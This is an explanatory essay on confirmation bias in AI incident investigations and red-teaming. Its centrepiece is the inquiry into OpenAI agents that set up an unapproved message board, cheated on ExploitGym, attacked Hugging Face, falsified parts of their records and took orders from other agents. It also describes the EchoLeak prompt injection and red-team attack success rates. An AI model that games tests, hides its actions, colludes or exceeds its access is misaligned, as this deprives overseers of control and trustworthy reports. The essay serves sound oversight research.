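# Confirmation bias in AI incident investigations and red-team reports, and the safeguards against it

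## What confirmation bias is, and where it can enter an AI report

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, select or interpret evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since about 1960, and accident investigators, doctors and forensic scientists now treat it as a hazard in their work. It is also a hazard for people who report on the misbehaviour of AI systems. Some of them conduct incident investigations, which examine what happened and why after an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Others run red-team exercises, in which people or AI systems try to make an AI system behave harmfully and report what they find. Both groups may have a fair idea of the answer before they begin.

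Confirmation bias usually means building a one-sided case while believing that one is weighing the evidence. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, called this "unwitting selectivity" and distinguished it from the work of a prosecutor, who deliberately and openly gathers evidence for one side. He conceded that the line between the two is hard to draw in practice.

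### The 2-4-6 task

In the classic experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

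The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "numbers going up in twos" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and then perhaps 1, 3, 5, and Wason will say yes both times. Those sets also fit the true rule, so the student can't discover the mistake by trying more like them. The student can discover it by trying a set that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 10, because a yes would show that the suspected rule is wrong.

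Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six had tried an average of eight sets each before their first announcement, while the 22 had averaged fewer than four. Wason also compared how often each student's sets conflicted with the student's written reasons and how often they agreed. The ratio of conflicts to agreements averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22.

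Nickerson recounts a fair objection from the psychologist Wetherick, who pointed out in 1962 that a set of numbers does not reveal the intention behind it. Someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may be confirming "up in twos" or trying to eliminate "consecutive even numbers". Wason went back to his data, ran more experiments, and concluded that some participants understood falsification but many did not. In his original experiment, thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them found the right one at their next announcement, after Wason told them they were wrong. An investigator seldom gets that help, because there is usually nobody who already knows why the AI system did what it did.

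### An honest investigator can have it too

Wason's students had no personal stake in whether the rule was "up in twos". Nickerson distinguished a motivated form of the bias, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form, in which they treat the evidence unevenly even though they don't care what the answer is. He considered both well documented.

One of the studies he reviewed closely resembles an AI investigator's reading of a record. In 1983 Darley and Gross showed two groups of people the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group led to believe that she came from a high socioeconomic background rated her performance above her grade level, and the group led to believe that she came from a low one rated it below. Because the viewers never met the child, their expectations affected how they interpreted the tape and not how she behaved.

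Removing an investigator's stake in the answer therefore does not remove their expectation of what it will be. Doing so is still worthwhile, because Nickerson found no reason to doubt the common belief that the bias is stronger when a question affects people personally.

A stake of that sort is a conflict of interest, which is a fact about someone's situation: the investigator, or the investigator's employer, gains from one answer. It may lead to deliberate slanting, or to the motivated form of confirmation bias, or to nothing at all. Several other biases sit close to confirmation bias, and writers on investigations often list them together:

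- A framing effect is a change in people's responses caused by how a task or question is presented. It requires no prior belief. Two testers with no opinion about a model will look for different things if someone hands them different instructions.
- Anchoring is the pull of information that arrives early, often a number. If the first message about an incident mentions 50 affected users, later estimates may stay near 50 even though nobody had reason to trust the figure. BehavioralEconomics.com's entry on *Confirmation bias* relates the two, since an early impression can harden into a belief.
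- Hindsight bias, as Bunn (2020), in *Making Sure Investigators Get It Right*, defines it, is the tendency to judge past events as more predictable than they were.
- Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out and not by its quality at the time.

Suppose an engineer gives a test system limited internet access and an AI agent uses it to break into another company's server. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks anyone could have predicted the break-in. A reviewer with outcome bias condemns the engineer for a decision that would have drawn no criticism if the agent had behaved. Unlike confirmation bias, neither requires the reviewer to have held a theory of the incident beforehand. The remedies therefore differ. Hiding the outcome from a reviewer, as psychologists do when they study the effects of outcome knowledge, does nothing about a theory the reviewer already held.

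### What investigators and red teams do

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an incident. The definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, property, communities or the environment, to disruption of critical infrastructure, or to violations of rights. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to an incident a "hazard".

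Their own subject is AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. To explain an agent's behaviour, investigators need its activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. The logs provide the transcript, a record of one run that includes the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. The documentation includes the exact model version and recent changes to training. Sometimes investigators must also rerun the incident with the same version and settings. In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after an agent acts against human intent, and the access they might need. METR's requests include running the models involved and analysing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,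 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Once the records are available, Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system (its training and design), in the context (the task, the tools, a web page with malicious text on it) and in cognitive errors, such as an agent's misreading of a request. They offer these as sources of hypotheses, and their case study, EchoLeak, shows why the hypotheses need testing. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker make it disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public evidence is consistent with two very different faults. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Reasoning traces would help to decide between these explanations, though Ezell and colleagues caution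 that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output.

Red-team exercises are less standardised. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six publicly reported exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or reporting. The questions they recommend to organisers indicate the main parts of an exercise. Organisers choose a threat model (the risk that the exercise probes), a team, its time and computing power, its instructions and a criterion of success, and somebody writes a report afterwards. The team may be hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or language models. A human or AI judge decides which outputs count as harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce such outputs.

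A red team's composition and resources can skew its findings even without confirmation bias. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers with limited time kept returning to whichever risk area easily produced harmful outputs, and they may have left harder areas entirely untested. This resembles the way Wason's students kept testing even numbers, but time pressure is enough to explain it.

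### Five points of entry

An expectation can enter an incident investigation or a red-team report at five points: the questions, the instructions, the choice of evidence, the judgement of that evidence and the explanation.

Confirmation bias can first enter through the questions an investigation or exercise sets out to answer. These are part of its scope, along with the dates, systems and records it may examine. An investigator who asks "Why did the model deceive its users?" has assumed the deception before examining any evidence. Dates can restrict an inquiry just as much, and the party under examination may choose them. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined July 7–13 as the period in scope for the inquiry into its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

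Instructions pass on their writer's expectations to testers who may have had none. This effect, called framing, also occurs with automated testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions while keeping the attacking model the same, and found that certain properties of the instructions predicted the attack success rate.

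Investigators then have to choose what to read, because a large incident can leave more transcripts than a team can get through. They search the transcripts themselves or ask an analysis agent (an AI system that reads and summarises records) to do it. An investigator who suspects sabotage will search for sabotage. Nickerson describes the same habit in experiments where participants had to choose among hypotheses. They preferred questions that would be answered "yes" if their favoured hypothesis were true.

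Confirmation bias can enter when someone judges a transcript. A judge who has heard that a model is dangerous may score an ambiguous transcript differently from one who has heard that the model is safe.

Bias can enter last when investigators explain the system's behaviour, because they may agree on what it did and still disagree about why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that a bad action is not enough to conclude that a model is misaligned (roughly, that it knowingly acts against its developer's intent), because the model may have had benign reasons. It adds that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly arrived at benign explanations. This is useful to know, but an investigator who therefore expects a benign explanation may stop at the first one that fits, just as a colleague who fears the worst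 may stop at the first sinister one.

Careful work at a later stage does not correct bias introduced earlier. If the search returned only suspicious transcripts, the report will be misleading even if a perfectly fair judge scores them correctly.

### Evidence that fits and evidence that discriminates

Bayes' rule gives a precise account of what goes wrong. Take two rival explanations, H1 and H2, and a piece of evidence E. In its likelihood-ratio form the rule reads:

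P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The left side is the odds between the explanations after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one explanation than under its rivals, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more diagnostic it is. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however well it seems to fit an explanation.

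Evidence can fit an explanation well and still only slightly favor it over another. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent on a programming test alters the scoring script instead of solving the problem. One explanation is that the agent has a hidden aim of getting high scores by any means. The other is that the task was broken and nobody could have completed it as set. Suppose the probability of cheating is 0.9 if the agent has the hidden aim and 0.6 if the task was broken. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so if the two explanations started out equally likely, the odds are now 1.5 to 1 in favor of the hidden aim. That gives it a probability of 60%, assuming there is no third explanation. An investigator who asks only how well the cheating fits a hidden aim sees the 0.9 and feels nearly certain.

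People tend to ask only how probable the evidence would be if their hypothesis were true, and not how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Nickerson reports experiments in which participants drew coloured beads from a bag and grew more confident in their guess about its contents even when the bead was equally probable whether the guess was right or wrong. He also reports Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom's argument that much of what is called confirmation bias amounts to this neglect of the second probability. If they are right, part of the remedy is to ask how probable the evidence would be if one were mistaken.

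Additional cases strengthen a conclusion less than they seem to. If three observations of cheating are independent of one another under either explanation, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises even odds to about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. But if all three agents copied the trick from one shared file, then given the first case, the second and third are equally probable under either explanation. Each of those two has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at the 60% reached after the first case.

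Searching for examples has a similar effect. Suppose cheating occurs in 2% of runs if one explanation is true and in 1% if the other is. Three transcripts drawn at random that all showed cheating would favour the first explanation by 8 to 1. But a search of 1,000 transcripts would almost certainly find three cases under either explanation, so presenting three is almost no evidence for one over the other. The full count would be informative, since the first explanation predicts about 20 cases and the second about 10.

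Better evidence comes from a test for which the explanations predict different results. The investigator could repair the programming task and run the agent again. Suppose the agent would still cheat with probability 0.7 if it had a hidden aim, and 0.1 if the broken task had been the cause. Continued cheating would then raise the probability of a hidden aim from 60% to 91%, and honest work would lower it to 33%. Investigators rarely have numbers like these, but they can usually tell whether a planned test could count against their explanation.

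### How other fields treat their own investigators

Industrial safety and healthcare recognised some time ago that accident investigators have biases too. Bunn, a human factors consultant, removed duplicates from a list of 188 cognitive biases on Wikipedia and screened the remaining 186 for relevance to investigators. Four experienced investigators reviewed the ratings. Twenty-five biases, including confirmation bias, were rated highly relevant, and 56% of those were placed in the evidence analysis phase. These are expert opinions on a list of uncertain quality, and they do not measure how often bias changes a finding. Bunn also drew on interviews with full-time investigators at an oil and gas company, who said their workload peaked while they were drafting recommendations, when they were already tired. He expects tired people to fall back on quick, bias-prone judgement.

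*Cognitive bias and adverse events*, an August 2020 fact sheet from the Australian state agency Safer Care Victoria, warns that reviewers with prior knowledge of a type of event are especially prone to bias, because familiarity affects what they look for and expect to find. This warning is hard to act on in any field where the people who understand a system best are the ones who built it. The agency recommends asking open questions, putting all the evidence in a table, and not releasing preliminary findings early unless someone is at imminent risk. Lazzara, Keebler and Rogers, in a 2022 article for the Joint Commission, an American healthcare accreditation body, also name confirmation bias as a problem in reviews of medical harm. Among other remedies, they suggest that senior figures leave the room from time to time so that their views do not decide the outcome.

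Safer Care Victoria calls awareness of bias the first step in managing it. Bunn is less confident that awareness helps, because people tend to see themselves as less biased than others, and trained investigators will probably think the warnings don't apply to them. He wants training only as a supplement to organisational controls, chiefly quality checks at fixed stages of the investigation. At the first check, before the fieldwork, someone asks whether the investigator is too inexperienced for the job or too familiar with the site.

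## How the terms of an investigation limit what it can find

Before investigators read any records, somebody has decided which dates they may examine, which questions they may answer and which records they will get. These terms limit the findings even if the investigators are unbiased. The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case to study because the investigators published their terms and a history of how their conclusions changed.

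On July 7, OpenAI's researchers began experiments with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. They launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. On July 8, some of the agents began exchanging messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, chiefly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

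Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organizations are non-profits that study AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their report on August 26.

### The dates

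OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that on June 26 a model had first gained administrator access to the internal server that agents later used as a message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Hugging Face's timeline and the transcripts support the end date. The investigators could not confirm the reason for the start date because doing so was out of scope.

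In the shorter summary mentioned earlier, Greenblatt gives the period as July 7–13, and some press reports also describe a single week. The scope covered 18 days, but the difference is small in practice because virtually all the transcripts date from the last seven. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server on July 6, which by its account erased the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then. For the rest of that early period, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

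These dates make sense if the incident is an attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had said at Black Hat, a security conference, that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13. Someone could reasonably describe the incident as "agents set up covert channels and used them to break into computer systems". The incident would then have begun in May, and the attack on Hugging Face would be one episode in it. Both descriptions are accurate, but choosing one also sets the dates, usually before anyone knows which description will explain more.

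The end date also weakened some conclusions about the days before it. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20 and reported that, by July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out, and they had no transcripts from that later week to check.

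### The questions

On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to their behaviour. The first six have close counterparts in the outline METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

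Several topics in METR's outline did not make it into the agreement, including how the behaviour arose in training. That was no minor item, since The Decoder describes the way an agent's motives arise from training and deployment as one of the outline's central questions. The two sides also agreed to leave out everything else that the seven questions did not cover. Each exclusion left something that the investigators could not conclude:

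| Excluded topic | What the investigators could not conclude |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Whether OpenAI's filters for hacking activity, which were off during the test, would have stopped the attack |
| Causes in training | Why the agents were inclined to cheat and to help one another |
| Wider patterns | Whether the behaviour in July was typical of these models |
| More harmful behaviour | Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances |
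| Extent of the compromise | How far the agents got into the systems they attacked, and whether they used the board to attack other targets |
| OpenAI's own inquiry and remedies | Whether OpenAI investigated competently, and whether its planned fixes would prevent another attack |

The investigators sometimes had a possible answer but could not pursue it. Agents on the board took assignments from other agents they had no obligation to obey. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this. The hypothesis is a good one, and someone with access to the training data could test it. Wijk and colleagues recorded it but noted that investigating it was out of scope.

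The investigators answered the seventh question by concluding that ExploitGym did contribute, largely because many of its tasks were impossible. They had no corresponding question about training. The report therefore covers the test's role in detail but contains almost nothing about training, the main alternative explanation. The two explanations are compatible, and the investigators never claim that the test was the main cause. But readers can't judge how much each contributed from evidence about only one of them.

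OpenAI's question is sensible, and none of this means that OpenAI asked it to shift the blame. Ezell and colleagues also tell investigators to look for causes in an agent's task and tools. An inquiry limited to training would have had the opposite fault of overlooking those causes.

The investigators also could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could study what the model had done in July, but nobody in the inquiry could test how it behaved under different conditions, such as whether it still cheated when given a solvable version of its task. Tests of this kind separate one explanation from another.

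### Which transcripts the investigators received

OpenAI chose the transcripts too. The investigators could not search its systems directly, but they could ask for more data and did so repeatedly. They started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the first visit. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had assembled this set of about 285 by searching for signs of the steps in an intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

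A security team would naturally run that search, because its job is to find the intruders. The results are much less useful for describing what the agents were doing in general. Almost every transcript in the set will contain signs of intrusion because it was selected for them, so the set can't be used to estimate how common intrusion was. Agents that organised the cheating, refused to join the attack, or spent the week on something else will be missing unless they happened to use the search terms. Wason's students searched for evidence in much the same way.

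The search also missed most of the attack. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned Hugging Face, and looked in their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of the messages being written. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The true figure was probably a little higher, because the tracing had failed to recognise some authors, and OpenAI estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

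For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts, close to one the investigators had proposed. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7–13 for the name of the message board and supplied 1,196 matches, 1,074 from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

They repeated the test with another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and matched six more to an agent in the set without finding the action. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the set contained records of only a bit over 90% of that activity. One untraced message in a sample of 100 is statistically compatible with about 5% of the activity coming from agents outside the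 set, so "well over 95%" may be slightly generous. The new set is still a very large improvement on the first.

Because the new rule did not mention the attack, it also returned agents that had used the board without attacking anyone. The investigators could now compare about 700 attackers with about 500 other board users, which they could not have done properly with transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion.

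However, the rule still left out every agent that never came across the board, and those were the great majority. Wijk and colleagues state that their analysis covers only agents that used the board, which makes it hard to explain why agents joined. For example, if most board users had unusually large computing budgets, that would help explain their joining only if such budgets were less common among agents that never joined.

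### What changed after each visit

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators worked from the evening of July 29 to the night of July 31 and interviewed about eight researchers. They received the full copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had constructed the datasets or how complete the datasets were.

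On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They also said they were willing to go ahead with the data they had if the report clearly described its limitations. OpenAI chose this faster option, saying that the broader data would take substantial extra time to put together, and invited them back to clear up their questions about the existing data sets.

During the second visit, on August 5–6, the investigators decoded many of the files on the board, worked out approximate times for the agents' actions and began to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Their second draft was much longer and better described how the agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages they sent. But the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, and they warned that their transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related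 to the attack. On August 12 OpenAI confirmed this, estimating the share at 30%, and invited them back to work on a more complete set.

The third visit, on August 15–16, changed the account most. With nearly all the board's users in the set, the investigators could follow the agents' large joint projects in order. They also learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

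Incomplete records can mislead careful readers, as one correction shows. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and the investigators had taken it for a phase of one of the projects. On the third visit they discovered that it was the name of an agent, usually one that was organising much of the work. They now estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

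Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of the incident and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly during our last time on premises", when they obtained the more complete data (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Transformer). Cotra gave a similar account to The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, and added that they had learned only on their last day about the complex way the agents organised themselves.

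The better data was probably not the only reason the findings changed. By the third visit the investigators also had better methods, more practice in reading the agents' private jargon, and permission to run analysis agents at ten times the original rate. Still, if the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had a set of transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion. They could not have told from that set which of their conclusions a better set would overturn.

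### Seven hundred out of how many?

The number most people remember from the report is 700. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* put it in the headline. As a measure of scale it is useful, and it corrected an earlier impression that only one or two agents had taken part. But it does not tell anyone how inclined the agents were to attack. For that one needs to know how many agents could have joined, and the report offers three groups to count:

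| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |
| On the board at any time up to July 13 | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Launched in the ExploitGym experiments | Tens of thousands | 3.5% at most |

The last figure depends on reading "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000, since 700 / 20,000 is 3.5%. If OpenAI launched 70,000 agents, the share would be 1%.

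All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The figure of over 90% covers agents that were already on the board when the attack became the board's main activity, so it comes closest to measuring how agents behaved once they had the opportunity. These agents were not typical, though, because many had reached the board while looking for a way to cheat. The 58% figure includes agents whose runs may have ended before there was an attack to join, so it doesn't distinguish agents that declined from agents that never had the choice.

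The small percentage is the easiest to misuse. It is a fair estimate of how often an ExploitGym agent launched that week became an attacker. It does not show that more than 96% of the agents behaved well, because most of them never used the board, and nobody knows how many would have joined the attack if they had.

A reader who already thinks these models are dangerous will probably find the 90% most informative, and a reader who thinks the incident was a fluke will prefer the 1% or the 3.5%. This is confirmation bias in choosing evidence, and it can happen without any misquotation, after the investigators have published all the numbers.

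The comparison between the two models has the same problem. About 95% of the attackers ran on the unreleased model, but OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative details of the launch, and without the number of agents launched on each model, we can't tell whether those agents were more likely to attack than the ones running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They would have been about 19 times as likely to attack if OpenAI had launched equal numbers on each model, but equally likely if 95% of all the launched agents ran on the unreleased model.

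### Was narrow access worth having?

The terms drew criticism as soon as the report appeared. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for bringing in outsiders, but pointed out that three people had six days to deal with more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. They accepted that OpenAI might have legitimate reasons for the restrictions, but objected that the company, with its own interests at stake, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

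Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, made a more specific complaint in a September 2 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the dates had prevented the investigators from examining both the message boards that agents used from May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. He also listed open questions, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet and whether the company had identified every unauthorised action they took.

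Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and so is not a hostile outsider, said in the same New York Times article that the inquiry had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. If he is right, the report gives the most detail on the less important events, and more care within the agreed dates could not have changed that.

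Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way when they arrived, its staff answered their questions during a busy period, and the company eventually gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. An OpenAI spokesperson called it an important one and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

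The critics' use of the report is good evidence for the investigators' side. Casar cites its figures of 1,200 and 700 agents when he tells Altman that the incident was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested. He could not have made that argument so forcefully if METR and Redwood had refused to start without wider terms. The third set of transcripts and the check on its completeness also support the report's account of what the agents did between July 8 and July 13 fairly well.

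But an argument for early access doesn't justify company control, because the investigators could have arrived on July 29 under terms that somebody else had set. Cotra seems to agree with the critics here, since Jackson and Ford report her view that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer access and data.

The narrow terms are only weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding something, because a company that was short of time or anxious about trade secrets would also want a narrow scope. OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice, confirmed that their first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, and replaced it with a much better one. This is modest evidence that OpenAI was open about the week of the attack, but it shows very little about the periods and topics that stayed out of scope.

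### When a gap becomes a bias

A limit on scope restricts what investigators examine. It would have the same effect on investigators with no expectations, so it is not itself confirmation bias. Confirmation bias occurs when someone treats an unexamined question as though the investigation had answered it, and fills in the answer they already expected.

The likelihood ratio from the previous section explains why this is an error. Let d be the probability that an investigation would report a certain problem if the problem existed, and assume that it never reports a problem that does not exist. If the report mentions no such problem, the likelihood ratio is

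P(no mention | problem) / P(no mention | no problem) = (1 − d) / 1 = 1 − d

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a problem is as likely as not to exist, and the report doesn't mention it. If the investigators looked hard enough to have an 80% chance of finding the problem if it existed, with no risk of a false alarm, its probability falls from 50% to about 17%. If the topic was out of scope, they had no chance of finding the problem, so the probability should stay at 50%, even if the rest of the report is excellent.

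The Hugging Face report identifies no problems in some areas because the investigators looked and found none, and in others because they did not look. They searched the transcripts for agents that had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of their own records and found none up to July 13. This is evidence that no agent had done so by then, although the investigators could not exclude a success that left no trace. They also found no fault with OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack, but this is not evidence that either was sound, because they had agreed not to examine them. A reader who trusts OpenAI could easily mistake the lack of criticism for approval.

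A reader who distrusts OpenAI can make the opposite mistake. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and wrote of evidence that OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour and let the evaluations continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the METR assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley's claim may well have support elsewhere. Casar's letter, for example, says that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and Jackson and Ford report that an internal team had noticed message board activity in late May. But citing the METR assessment for the claim would credit its investigators with a finding they never made. According to CyberScoop, Hawley himself complained that the auditors "had limited visibility" into what led to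 the attack and what followed it.

The investigators tried to prevent both mistakes by putting the excluded topics near the beginning of the report, giving OpenAI's reasons for the dates, and often noting where a question had gone past the agreed limits. Apollo Research, which signed an agreement in November to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, has gone further and promised that its reports will list the questions it could not assess, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The new assessments will still leave many questions out. METR is also one of the new assessors, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the scope of its assessment is again narrower than METR had proposed.

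## How instructions shape what a red team finds

The organisers of a red-team exercise can limit its findings, much as OpenAI's terms limited the Hugging Face inquiry. They do this largely through instructions that tell testers what harm to look for and often how to look for it. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues listed instructions among the many things organisers should document, but their survey of six exercises could not measure how much the wording mattered. In 2026, Feffer and a larger group of colleagues tried to measure this by giving the same AI attacker different instructions and counting its successes.

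### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

They first collected 228 published accounts of red-teaming, 38 describing exercises with human testers and 190 describing automated methods. Three of the researchers read overlapping parts of the collection and sorted the differences between instructions into thirteen dimensions. The experiment examined four of these: how specifically the instructions name the risk, how long they are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the testers' role, the method of evaluation, the format for findings, the limits on time and computing power, whether testers work simultaneously, and their incentives.

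Red-team instructions vary widely. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make its assistant "behave badly" and suggested some topics, but did not define harm. Meta named hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and explained each one. Instructions for people often list forbidden actions, whereas instructions for AI agents often tell the agent that no legal or ethical limits apply to it. Two teams can therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with very different instructions.

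The review covers only what organisers chose to publish. Some released their full instructions, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

### The experiment

Feffer and colleagues used five real sets of instructions for human testers as templates, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An AI model rewrote each template for three types of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 instruction sets.

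One small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts for each set and refined them with an attack method called PAIR. The researchers tested these prompts on five models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family, including GLM-4.7-Flash itself. All five have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave valid results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success. The success rates include any errors in this scoring.

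Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Examples and definitions both make a vague request more concrete, but the researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition draws a boundary that may prompt a refusal. They did not test this explanation.

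Medium-length instructions had the lowest success rate, at 0.149, compared with 0.180 for short ones and 0.192 for long ones. The researchers suggest that short instructions may leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones may supply useful context, while medium ones may restrict the attacker without helping it much.

The effect of specificity depended on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Named in general | Narrowed to one area | Narrowed to one specific request |
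|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 (loss of copyright) | 0.153 (a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*) |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 (loss of life) | 0.125 (making the poison ricin) |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 (self-harm) | 0.227 (one method of self-harm) |

More specific instructions did worse for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific ones did best for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the rate for physical harm fell sharply, from 0.139 when the instructions named physical harm in general to about 0.05 at both narrower levels. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm outright triggers the model's refusals, while broader requests avoid them.

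However, the columns of the table differ in more than specificity. Copying a novel is a different kind of harm from taking away someone's autonomy, and models may guard against the two quite differently. With only one specific request for each type of harm, nobody can separate the effect of specificity from the effect of choosing that request.

### How firm are the results?

The findings on examples and definitions are less firm than the number of attempts makes them look. The researchers experimentally assigned the type of harm and the level of specificity, but they did not vary examples or definitions separately from the rest of the template. Of the five templates, Anthropic's and AISI's had examples, and Meta's and AISI's had definitions. Other differences between the templates, such as length, could therefore explain the findings. AISI's original had 373 words and KAIST's had 73.

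This comparison has five templates, not 20,812 separate pieces of evidence. If examples made no difference, the two templates that contain them would still rank as the top two one time in ten.

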